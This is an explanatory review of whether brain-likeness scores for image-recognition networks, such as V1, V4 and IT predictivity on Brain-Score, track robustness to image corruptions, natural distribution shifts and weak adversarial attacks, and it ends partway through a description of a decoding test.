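# Do neural predictivity scores track robustness to image corruptions and natural distribution shift?

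## What are brain-likeness scores, and which robustness tests are they compared with?

An image-recognition network takes the pixels of a picture and returns a guess at what the picture shows. It is made of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. A training algorithm adjusts the connections between units until the guesses mostly agree with human labels. These networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

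During the 2010s, neuroscientists found that units in artificial neural networks respond to pictures similarly to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. A brain-likeness score measures this similarity. The most common kind is neural predictivity, which measures how well a network's activations predict a brain's recorded responses to the same images.

Robustness, a separate property, is a network's ability to keep recognising objects when images differ from those it was trained on, for instance because of fog or a blurred lens, or because the object is drawn rather than photographed. People do this easily, while networks lose accuracy, sometimes a great deal. The primate visual system also copes well with noise, and according to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), this has led researchers to ask whether a network's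 robustness is related to how well it matches the brain.

If neural predictivity scores track robustness, brain recordings could help engineers choose or build robust networks. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason for hope. It reports that putting a simulation of the first visual area of the cortex in front of ordinary networks improved their performance by 18% on a mixture of deliberate attacks and common image corruptions. This one successful design doesn't establish whether a higher score signals robustness across networks in general. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best-known scoring platform, presents it as a benchmark for the brain sciences and expressly does not claim that high scores would yield better machine-learning models.

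The question also matters to neuroscientists. A network that predicts neural responses well on clean images but fails on images with light snow is at best a partial account of a visual system that handles snow easily. If brain-likeness scores do not reflect such failures, they miss something important about vision.

### V1, V2, V4 and IT

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the back of the head, in the primary visual cortex (V1), then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This route is called the ventral stream. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) describes these four areas as the core of the circuit primates use to recognise objects. Researchers long modelled each area separately, and their models give a rough idea of what each one does: edge detectors for V1, and models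 of texture for V2, curvature for V4 and faces for IT. Neurons in the later areas respond to larger parts of the scene and depend less on an object's exact position.

Most of the recordings used to compute the scores come from electrodes in macaque monkeys. Some studies instead use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of people, which tracks blood flow and so averages over very many neurons.

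### How a neural predictivity score is computed

The V4 and IT benchmark in the 2018 Brain-Score paper, for example, uses 2,560 greyscale images, each showing a computer-rendered object (such as a car, face or chair) placed on a natural background at a random position, size and pose. Two macaques viewed the images for 100 milliseconds each, with about 50 repetitions per image, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The experimenters averaged each site's firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, producing a table with one row per image and one column per recording site.

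The network then processes the same pictures, and the activations of one of its layers form a second table with the same rows. Researchers have to choose which layer to use, because a modern network may have a hundred layers or more and the ventral stream has only a handful of areas. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, followed the common practice of reporting whichever layer predicts the brain area best. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, picked the best layer separately for each neuron, but this raised average predictivity in V4 only from 0.768 to 0.78. They also found that for many neurons the first layer of a standard network, ResNet50, did almost as well as the best one, at least on naturalistic images, so good scores are apparently not hard to get.

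A layer can have many thousands of units, far more than there are pictures, so a regression with a free weight for every unit would fit noise. The next step is therefore to reduce the number of variables. Schrimpf and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which replaces the units with the 1,000 weighted combinations that vary most across a set of ImageNet pictures. They then ran a partial least squares regression, which finds combinations of activations that vary together with the neural responses, and kept 25 of these combinations. Ren and Bashivan regressed the neural responses directly on principal components, without partial least squares.

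The regression is a linear map, y = Xw + ε, where y is one neuron's responses, X the reduced activations, w the weights to fit and ε the noise in the recording. Kubilius and colleagues fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures and predicted the neuron's responses to the other 10%, using ten different splits so that each picture was held out once. Only the held-out predictions count towards the score. The raw score for a brain area is the median, over its neurons, of the correlation between predicted and measured responses. The median is safer than the mean here because a few very badly predicted neurons can pull the mean down.

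Neurons do not fire identically when the same picture appears twice, and a network that always returns the same activations cannot predict the difference. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, point out that a model that captures a neuron's tuning perfectly can therefore score poorly, so researchers compare raw scores with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score a perfect model could reach. They usually estimate it by dividing the repeats of each picture into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the two sets of averages, a method that *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives from the theory of test reliability. Averages of half the repeats are noisier than averages of all of them, so the Spearman-Brown formula corrects the split-half correlation upwards from r to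 2r / (1 + r), which turns 0.6 into 0.75. Researchers also discard the noisiest neurons before scoring a model. Ren and Bashivan kept only those whose internal consistency, a similar reliability measure, exceeded 0.7.

Dividing by the ceiling puts scores on a scale where 1 means "as good as the data allow". For example, Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation page describes a model that scores 0.8 against a ceiling of 0.8 and so receives a 1. The sample output in Brain-Score's code repository lists a raw IT score of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. The final score is the square of the plain ratio, 0.276, and can be read roughly as the share of explainable variance that the model explains. Three papers could therefore report IT scores of 0.23, 0.28 and 0.08 for the same network.

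The ceiling also depends on how a perfect model is defined. Under a within-animal ceiling, a perfect network matches one brain as well as that brain matches itself. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for also comparing the network with other brains, because one brain typically predicts another less well than the within-animal ceiling would suggest.

### Representational similarity analysis

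Neural predictivity is a generous measure because the regression can find the right information anywhere in a layer, and the score ignores everything else in the layer that has no counterpart in the brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require a fitted map. It measures how different the patterns of activity are for every pair of images, for example as one minus their correlation, and puts the results in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The score is the agreement between the brain's table and the network's. Without reweighting, all units count equally, so a layer with a lot of activity unlike the brain's will score worse under RSA than under regression, and a high score by one method does not guarantee a high score by the other. RSA can also include a fitting step. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*,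 a study of human IT that used 62 images (1,891 pairs), reweighted the network's principal components and layers to fit the brain data before comparing the tables, then tested the fit on new images and new people.

### What Brain-Score contains

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers upload a network, and the platform runs it through the benchmarks. In 2018 the overall score was the mean of three scores, for V4, IT and behaviour. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, the platform now covers dozens of experimental datasets. Population studies often take their scores directly from it.

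*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform as a table with a row per model and a column per benchmark, and the columns fall into three groups. The neural group covers V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural group compares a network's choices with those of humans or monkeys. In one of these benchmarks, 1,472 people saw pictures for 100 milliseconds and picked which of two objects they had seen. A network scores well if it finds the same pictures hard that people did, so one that made no mistakes would not get full marks. Other behavioural benchmarks measure error consistency, which is how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

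The third group, engineering, measures how well a network performs a task, without comparing it to brains or human behaviour. It includes ordinary ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Engineering benchmarks do not count towards the overall score. If they did, the overall score would correlate with robustness to corruption partly by construction. There is still some overlap, because several behavioural benchmarks use data that Geirhos and colleagues collected from people looking at degraded images. The behavioural average, and therefore the overall score, already reflects how networks handle noise and blur. The neural scores are less affected by this overlap. They also have less influence on the overall score than the equal weighting of neural and behavioural averages would suggest, which is one reason to look at them separately.

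### The robustness tests

Every robustness test first measures clean accuracy, the share of ordinary ImageNet validation images that a network labels correctly. The test then changes the images and measures accuracy again.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs. Each is applied at five levels of severity, giving 75 versions of the test. The noise group contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur group imitates poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the digital group contains altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. The object and its label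 stay the same. Later papers give different counts. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, gives 19 because it includes the four extra corruptions, one per group, that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for further experiments.

Many population studies report ImageNet-C results as accuracy averaged over corruptions and severities. The original paper instead used a corruption error, which adds up a network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but this doesn't by itself show greater robustness, because ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the extra errors that corruption causes, they found hardly any improvement from AlexNet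 to ResNet.

The remaining test sets use new images instead of altered ones. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet categories. As Ren and Bashivan note, their textures and fine local patterns are unlike those of ImageNet photographs, so a network that relies on fur texture to identify cats will do poorly on them. ImageNet-Sketch departs further from photographs, with sketch-like images for each ImageNet category.

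ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs in the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. To a person, the new photographs look much like the originals, but networks of the time lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on them. Its similarity to ImageNet makes ImageNet-V2 the mildest of the natural shifts and a test of whether a network has adapted too closely to the quirks of one dataset.

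Two harder test sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, also consist of photographs. ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that an existing network had misclassified. The A stands for "adversarial", although the images were not altered. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects at home in odd poses, such as a chair lying on its back, from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds. ObjectNet mainly changes the viewpoint and setting, with little change in image style or quality.

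Unlike these tests, an adversarial attack uses an algorithm to search for the tiny change to an image's pixels that most damages one particular network's performance. The size of the change is capped so that a person would barely notice it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over disturbances chosen without regard to the network, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance over small disturbances tailored to it. A network can improve on one without improving on the other, so a correlation between brain scores and adversarial accuracy does not show that brain scores also correlate with accuracy on foggy images.

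### How a population study works

To test whether brain scores track robustness, researchers measure both for many networks. They plot each network as a point, with its brain score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. If the points rise from left to right, networks with higher brain scores tend to be more robust.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compares models' average scores on Brain-Score with their accuracy under adversarial attack. Brain-Score listed results for 434 models, but only 197 were available in its registry. Of those, 72 would not load or did not suit ImageNet, and the attack software could not run on seven more, which left 118. The seven were the hybrids with a simulated V1, so the study excluded the networks built to be both brain-like and robust.

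Researchers summarise such a graph with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. In the study by Hoak and colleagues, average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack, which corresponds to an r of about 0.36. At least 87% of the variance was left unexplained, so anyone who used the score to pick a robust network would often pick wrong. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of the original values. It suits cases where the relation is curved or a few extreme models would dominate the result. Ahlert and colleagues preferred it because they cared about how the models ranked, not whether the relation was linear.

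The number of networks compared also matters. With 118 networks, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 33, the number Ren and Bashivan used to compare recognition accuracy with neural predictivity, the correlation has to reach about 0.34, so a study of that size can easily miss a modest relation. The networks in large samples are rarely independent, though. The 118 include nine numbered versions of a single design called ReAlnet, and such near-copies add little evidence.

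The spread of brain scores along the horizontal axis is just as important. If all networks have nearly the same score, measurement noise determines their order and the correlation shrinks towards zero, even if a real relation exists. There are signs of this problem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes Brain-Score results as flat over six years and suggests this may be partly because the models have converged on similar internal representations. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a broad range of current vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching videos and found that very different models reached similar scores.

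Even a strong correlation would not show that brain-likeness makes a network robust, because the networks compared differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both properties. The most obvious confounder is clean accuracy, since a network that recognises more ordinary photographs usually recognises more foggy ones too. Some studies therefore look at effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy.

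## Does a better match to V1 go with robustness to corruptions, or only to adversarial attacks?

For V1, the evidence that a better match goes with robustness is much weaker for corruptions than for adversarial attacks. Much of the interest in brain scores and robustness goes back to a graph in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020). The graph plotted 30 networks by how well they predicted V1 recordings and how well they withstood adversarial attacks, and showed a strong correlation. Some later work treats such findings as evidence about corruptions too. For example, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) cites recent studies as showing a positive correlation between brain similarity and robustness to image corruptions.

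### The correlation with adversarial robustness

The recordings came from 102 single neurons in macaque V1. The experimenters showed 450 images 20 times each, for 100 milliseconds at a time. According to *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026), the dataset's makers took 15 photographs of surfaces such as tree bark, synthesised new textures with the same statistics, and scrambled these into noise that kept the mix of coarse and fine detail but lost the structure. None of the 450 images was an ordinary photograph of an object.

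Of the 30 networks, 27 were designs such as AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet without adversarial training. The other three were ResNet50s with adversarial training, meaning they learned from images that an algorithm had altered to cause errors.

The attacks in the test were "white-box", meaning that the attacking algorithm had full access to the network. It repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's error. The attacks were also extremely weak. Under one of the three limits on their size, no pixel could change by more than 1/1020 of the brightness range, a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The team chose such weak attacks because stronger ones pushed the accuracy of ordinary networks close to chance, leaving too little variation between networks to measure a correlation.

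Explained variance in V1 correlated with accuracy under these attacks at r = 0.85. Dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, so clean accuracy does not explain it. Part of the increase is probably because adversarially trained networks have low clean accuracy, so the division raises their scores more. Without the three adversarially trained networks, r was 0.73. With attacks four times stronger, r was 0.82, but most ordinary networks were then near chance, so this figure largely reflects three networks with both high explained variance and high accuracy under attack.

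Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found a similar result with different V1 recordings (166 neurons and 6,250 images) and 40 networks, 14 of which had some form of robustness training. Accuracy under the same weak attacks correlated with V1 predictivity at 0.772, or 0.696 when they fitted the neurons with a different kind of regression. However, networks trained against larger attacks predicted V1 better up to a modest attack size, after which the V1 score stopped rising.

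The correlation of r = 0.85 across those 30 networks means that V1 fit accounts for about 72% of the variation in accuracy under very weak attacks. Among the 27 networks without adversarial training, r = 0.73 and V1 fit accounts for about 53%. The usual 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.87, even when several ResNets and DenseNets are treated as independent designs. These results are good evidence that, in pools like this, a network with a better V1 score will usually resist weak attacks better, but they are not evidence about networks outside the pool's range or about corruptions.

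A correlation between V1 match and adversarial robustness doesn't show that the match produces the robustness. The simulated V1 in Dapello and colleagues' hybrid networks includes random variation that imitates the unreliable firing of real neurons. Removing this variation left the V1 score almost unchanged, but lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5 points. Toosi and Issa (2022), in *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, also found that V1 predictivity correlated less strongly with adversarial robustness than with how straight a path a network's activations follow as a film plays.

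### The missing correlation with corruptions

Dapello and colleagues also tested some of their networks on ImageNet-C. When two reviewers questioned why the paper included common corruptions, the team replied that scores on them generally do not correlate with V1 similarity. The reply gave no coefficient, and the published paper reports the correlation only for attacks. Its supplement lists accuracy on each corruption for four main networks from the pool and the new designs, which is too few to calculate a useful correlation. The claim therefore rests on the team's statement, though it goes against their own interest and the results for the four networks support it.

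All three adversarially trained networks in the pool explained V1 better than every other network. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 52.3% under attack, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet50, but it did worse on ImageNet-C, with 32.3% compared with 38.8%. A third ResNet50, trained on images with specially chosen noise and altered styles, scored 17.3% under attack and 52.6% on ImageNet-C. It explained V1 less well than the adversarially trained ResNet50 but scored 20 points higher on corrupted images.

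Part of the adversarially trained network's deficit comes from its lower overall accuracy, which is 62.4% on clean images against 75.6% for the ordinary network. Dividing corruption accuracy by clean accuracy, as the team did for attacks, gives 0.52 for the adversarially trained network and 0.51 for the ordinary one. By this measure, adversarial training made almost no difference to corruption robustness, while it roughly quadrupled the same ratio for attacks.

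*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a large benchmark, found that adversarial training typically makes a given design significantly worse on most shifted test sets. But *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) showed, in tests on small images and a 100-category version of ImageNet, that it can improve accuracy on corrupted images if the size of the training attacks is well chosen. Whether V1 fit and corruption accuracy rise together may therefore depend on the size of those attacks.

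### Spatial frequency as an explanation

Any image can be split into patterns of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as the texture of fur. Vision scientists measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark alternations across one degree of the visual field, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

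Kong and colleagues showed their networks small striped patches at ten spatial frequencies and measured which frequency each unit preferred. In ordinary networks, a large share of units preferred the finest stripes, at almost nine cycles per degree. Few neurons in macaque V1 do, and about three quarters of those in the comparison recordings preferred between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree. Adversarially trained networks had fewer units tuned to fine detail, but still many. On a scale where 1 means the same distribution as V1, adversarial training raised ResNet50's score from 0.763 to 0.817 and the smaller ResNet18's only from 0.771 to 0.790. Across all 40 networks, this frequency score had a correlation of 0.544 with accuracy under attack and 0.663 with V1 predictivity.

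This suggests a reason for the 2020 correlation. Small attacks on ordinary networks are more concentrated in fine detail than natural images are. Training against attacks makes a network rely less on fine detail, which also makes it more similar to V1.

Kong and colleagues had less success with a second mechanism, the eigenspectrum, which describes how the variance of a population's responses is spread over principal components, from the largest to the smallest. In V1 the variance of the nth component falls roughly as n^(−α), with α about 1. Stringer and colleagues' theory holds that when α is below 1, tiny changes in an image can cause unbounded changes in the response. All the networks had an α below the V1 value, and adversarially trained ones generally came a little closer to it than their normally trained counterparts. But across the 40 networks, the correlation between α and accuracy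 under attack was only 0.362, and a non-significant 0.159 when the team used the other regression method to pick each network's V1 layer.

The frequency account also applies to corruptions, because different corruptions damage different parts of the spectrum. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Pixel noise is spread evenly over frequencies, so compared with natural images it is concentrated in fine detail, meaning high frequencies. Many kinds of blur also remove or alter fine detail, while fog and lowered contrast mainly change low frequencies. A network that relies mainly on low frequencies should therefore cope well with noise and blur and badly with fog and lowered contrast.

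Yin and colleagues tested this by filtering the high frequencies out of every image before it reached a ResNet50. The table shows how much this changed accuracy on the 12 corruptions they ran, next to the accuracies that Dapello and colleagues measured for the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet50. The two studies' baselines differ because Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions themselves, without the file compression in the published ImageNet-C.

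| Group | Corruption | Ordinary ResNet50 (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet50 (%) | Change from adversarial training (points) | Change from removing high frequencies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 29.6 | 23.6 | −6.0 | +4.1 |
| Noise | Shot | 27.9 | 22.3 | −5.6 | +6.0 |
| Noise | Impulse | 24.5 | 14.8 | −9.7 | +5.3 |
| Blur | Defocus | 38.8 | 24.4 | −14.4 | +7.8 |
| Blur | Glass | 26.1 | 34.3 | +8.2 | +18.1 |
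| Blur | Motion | 37.9 | 33.2 | −4.7 | not run |
| Blur | Zoom | 34.5 | 34.9 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| Weather | Snow | 30.1 | 29.5 | −0.6 | not run |
| Weather | Frost | 36.7 | 31.2 | −5.5 | not run |
| Weather | Fog | 43.6 | 8.4 | −35.2 | −16.8 |
| Weather | Brightness | 66.8 | 54.1 | −12.7 | −7.6 |
| Digital | Contrast | 38.8 | 10.2 | −28.6 | −9.8 |
| Digital | Elastic | 44.8 | 48.4 | +3.6 | +5.7 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 47.0 | 56.3 | +9.3 | +9.6 |
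| Digital | JPEG | 55.1 | 58.7 | +3.6 | −9.4 |

The filtered network behaves almost exactly as predicted. It does better on every noise and blur corruption in the test, and on pixelation and elastic stretching. It does worse on fog, brightness and contrast. The only surprise is that it also does worse on JPEG compression.

For the adversarially trained network, the prediction holds on low-frequency corruptions. Fog and contrast account for about two thirds of its deficit on ImageNet-C, and without them it trails the ordinary network by under three points instead of 6.5. The predicted gains on noise did not appear, and it did much worse on defocus blur. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 83% but lowered it on fog from 90% to 73%. The benefit at high frequencies seems to depend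 on the dataset and the details of training, while the loss on fog appeared in both cases.

Dapello and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the filters for frequencies above two cycles per degree from their simulated V1. Accuracy rose by about seven points on noise and by four to twelve points on the blurs, but fell by 9.5 points on fog. Average accuracy on corruptions rose by 1.9 points, although the simulation had become a poorer copy of V1. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) found a similar split on CIFAR-10 with a training scheme modelled on how human vision matures. The scheme helped on noise and several blurs and did harm on brightness and contrast, though it also helped on snow and frost.

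Frequency content is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that low frequencies are harder to learn to ignore because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

If V1 scores partly reflect a preference for lower frequencies, networks with higher scores should do better on some corruptions and worse on others. V1 scores can then be uncorrelated with average robustness over all 15 corruptions even if they correlate with robustness to several individual ones. Studies of blur training give some evidence that a preference for lower frequencies helps on some corruptions. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* found that networks trained on strongly blurred images predicted macaque V1 responses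 better than standard networks did, and *Better Models Through Worse Images* found that blur training improved recognition under noise as well as blur. The direct test would be to correlate V1 scores with robustness to each corruption separately, over a large pool of networks.

Brain data also give a reason to expect little robustness from matching V1 alone. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* reports that the brain responds much less to noise in higher, object-selective cortex than in V1. If the visual system reduces noise mostly after V1, a network could match V1 closely and still pass the noise on to its later layers.

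### More recent comparisons

In 2026, Yerxa and colleagues tested models on the same 102 neurons, and an adversarially trained AlexNet again matched V1 better than the standard one. But it got only 39.1% correct on images with altered styles, noise, blur and other distortions, while the standard one got 43.4%. Their own network, which learns each layer separately from simulated video, fitted V1 about as well as the adversarially trained AlexNet, yet the version with its first two stages frozen scored more than nine points higher on the distorted images, at 48.5%. The best V1 score in the comparison went to a bank of hand-built filters for orientation and spatial frequency, which cannot recognise objects without a trained classifier on top.

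Results from networks designed to resemble V1 are mixed. Adding a simulated V1 stage to ResNet50 raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 38.8% to 40.0%. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) got larger relative gains by also simulating the stages before V1 (*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*). In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, only one of the V1-inspired components improved overall accuracy on corrupted images, from 27.8% to 28.3%.

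The most favourable result for V1 over many models comes from *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, which compares the effective robustness of 70 ImageNet-trained networks with their representational similarity to human fMRI recordings. Robustness to shifts that alter texture correlated positively and consistently with similarity to V1 and V2, whether participants had viewed natural or synthetic images. This result covers one family of shifts and is compatible with the 2020 team's remark to their reviewers, because fog and lowered contrast make an object harder to see without altering its texture.

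## Do V4 and IT scores track accuracy on corrupted, rendered and restyled images?

V4 and IT are closer than V1 to the stage at which the brain recognises objects, so their scores might better predict whether a network will recognise a dog in falling snow or in a painting. Yerxa and colleagues cite several studies in which networks that matched V1 better also had more human-like recognition, but they consider it unclear whether the trend holds for deeper areas.

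Two population studies directly address this question, and their results conflict. Ren and Bashivan found no correlation between V4 predictivity and accuracy on any of four shifted test sets. In *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) found a moderate positive correlation between IT predictivity and accuracy on unfamiliar image styles. Both results may be correct, because the two studies measured very different things.

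### V4 predictivity and four shifted test sets

The V4 recordings came from three macaques, who saw each image between 31 and 51 times. The naturalistic set had 640 greyscale pictures, each showing one of 64 computer-rendered objects, such as a boat or a piece of fruit, on an unrelated photographic background. The synthetic set had complex patterns of curves and texture, with no nameable objects. An earlier team had made these images by modelling each recording site from AlexNet's activations, then using an optimisation algorithm to generate images that would control the sites. They optimised some images to drive one site as hard as possible, and others to drive one site while keeping the rest quiet.

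Ren and Bashivan fitted each network's regression on naturalistic images only, then used it to predict responses to both naturalistic and synthetic images. The 38 networks scored between 0.68 and 0.84 on naturalistic images and between 0.35 and 0.61 on synthetic ones. For ResNet50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to naturalistic images was above 0.6 at 85% of the sites and below 0.4 at none. For synthetic images, it was above 0.6 at 38% of the sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

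Fitting the regression on synthetic images instead raised the synthetic score, but the new map almost completely failed to predict responses to naturalistic images. ResNet50's units apparently hold enough information to predict V4 responses within either set, but a map learned on one set predicts the other poorly. The score behind any claim that a network "matches V4" therefore depends heavily on which images the monkeys saw.

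Five of the 38 networks had no final classification layer, so Ren and Bashivan measured the accuracy of the other 33 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. They computed Spearman's correlation between each accuracy and each of the two V4 scores, and none of the eight correlations was significant. Networks that lost less accuracy under shift also did not have a smaller gap between their naturalistic and synthetic V4 scores.

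Ordinary ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with V4 predictivity in this pool either. The p-values were 0.46 for naturalistic images and 0.07 for synthetic ones, which for 33 networks correspond to correlations of about 0.13 and 0.32. The null result is therefore not specific to corrupted, rendered or restyled images.

Other findings in the same paper suggest why. For many V4 sites, the first layer of ResNet50 predicts responses to naturalistic images almost as well as the best layer. If simple early features are enough for a good score, the score contains little information about the later layers, where the network identifies the object. Scores on synthetic images depend somewhat more on later layers, since the layer that best predicted a site's responses to them was on average 1.29 layers later than the best layer for naturalistic images.

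The score is also coarse. Ren and Bashivan compared the image-by-image predictions of sets of five models whose predictivity for a given site differed by at most 2%, and found that the predictions often disagreed widely. Two networks can therefore have the same V4 score while getting different images right, and they may not handle fog equally well.

Training data may also cause V4 predictivity and accuracy on restyled images to diverge. ResNet50 predicted V4 better after ordinary ImageNet training than after CLIP training on 400 million captioned internet pictures. ResNeXt, a related design, also did better with ImageNet than with 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Web-scale training generally raises accuracy on renditions and sketches, so networks trained this way tend to have low V4 scores but high accuracy on those images. Greater depth and width, by contrast, mostly improved V4 predictivity,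 at least among the ResNets.

The mix of networks probably contributed too. Twelve of the 33 were ResNet50s with adversarial training, and nine more were ResNet50s with other training recipes. As the V1 comparison showed, adversarial training can improve a network's match to the brain while lowering its average accuracy on ImageNet-C. Including such networks would push a correlation between V4 predictivity and corruption accuracy towards zero or below. Ren and Bashivan do not report the correlations without the adversarially trained networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

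### Adversarial accuracy and the inverted U

Accuracy under adversarial attack was the only recognition measure that correlated with V4 predictivity. Ren and Bashivan attacked each network at several strengths, using two ways of limiting the size of the image change, and averaged the accuracies. This average correlated significantly with predictivity on naturalistic images but not on synthetic ones. At individual attack strengths, the correlation was significant only for small attacks, which fits the earlier V1 result.

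The pool also allowed a cleaner comparison among nine adversarially trained ResNet50s that differed only in the size of the attacks used in training. Attack size ranged from 0.01 to 5, measured as the Euclidean length of the change over all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over a standard 224 by 224 colour image, a size of 3 shifts each value by about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and a size of 0.25 shifts each value by about a sixth of a step.

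V4 predictivity was highest for networks trained on attacks of intermediate size and lower at both ends of the range. Kong and colleagues had likewise found that V1 predictivity stopped rising beyond a modest attack size.

Ren and Bashivan write in their abstract that the degree of robustness did not predict the V4 score, but they also report a significant correlation on naturalistic images. The inverted U probably explains this apparent contradiction. Networks trained on large attacks should withstand large attacks best, but they predict V4 less well than some networks trained on smaller attacks. So among adversarially trained networks, more robustness does not reliably mean a better V4 match.

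Adversarial training helped on the synthetic images. Of the 38 networks, the five with the highest synthetic scores had all undergone it. In the network trained on attacks of size 0.25, the recording sites gained almost equally on naturalistic images, but some gained far more than others on synthetic images.

This benefit may not extend to IT. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues compared how well 135 networks predicted recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Fifteen of the networks were trained against noise or adversarial attacks. The researchers report that adversarial training did not affect prediction accuracy.

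### IT predictivity and unfamiliar image styles

People recognise a car in a cartoon as easily as in a photograph. One explanation is that IT already represents the two cars so similarly that a simple readout tuned to one style also works for the other. Another is that brain areas after IT do additional work to handle new styles. Gusti Bagus and colleagues tested the first explanation by training a decoder on one image style and applying it, unchanged, to others.

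The training style, HvM, consists of the images of rendered objects on natural backgrounds used in Brain-Score's original V4 and IT benchmark. Of the 12 test styles, four were derived from the HvM images: silhouettes, outlines, skeletons and convex hulls (the shape of a rubber band stretched around the object). Five were line drawings, cartoons, mosaics, sketches and paintings. The other three were colour photographs, greyscale photographs and pictures rendered in a simulated 3D world. Each style had at least 60 images from ten object classes.

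For an artificial network, the test works as follows:

1. The network processes HvM images, and the researchers record the activations of the layer that they associate with IT.
2. They fit a linear classifier on these activations, with one set of weights per object class. The method, ridge regression, chooses the weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², where X holds the activations and Y the correct classes. The term with λ penalises large weights, which stops the classifier from fitting noise.
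3. They freeze the weights and run the network on the 12 other styles. Neither the network nor the decoder learns anything from these images.
4. For each image, they pair the correct class with a wrong one and count a success if the decoder gives the correct class the higher probability. A decoder that guesses succeeds 50% of the time.
5. They average the results into one accuracy per network and compare it with the network's IT predictivity.

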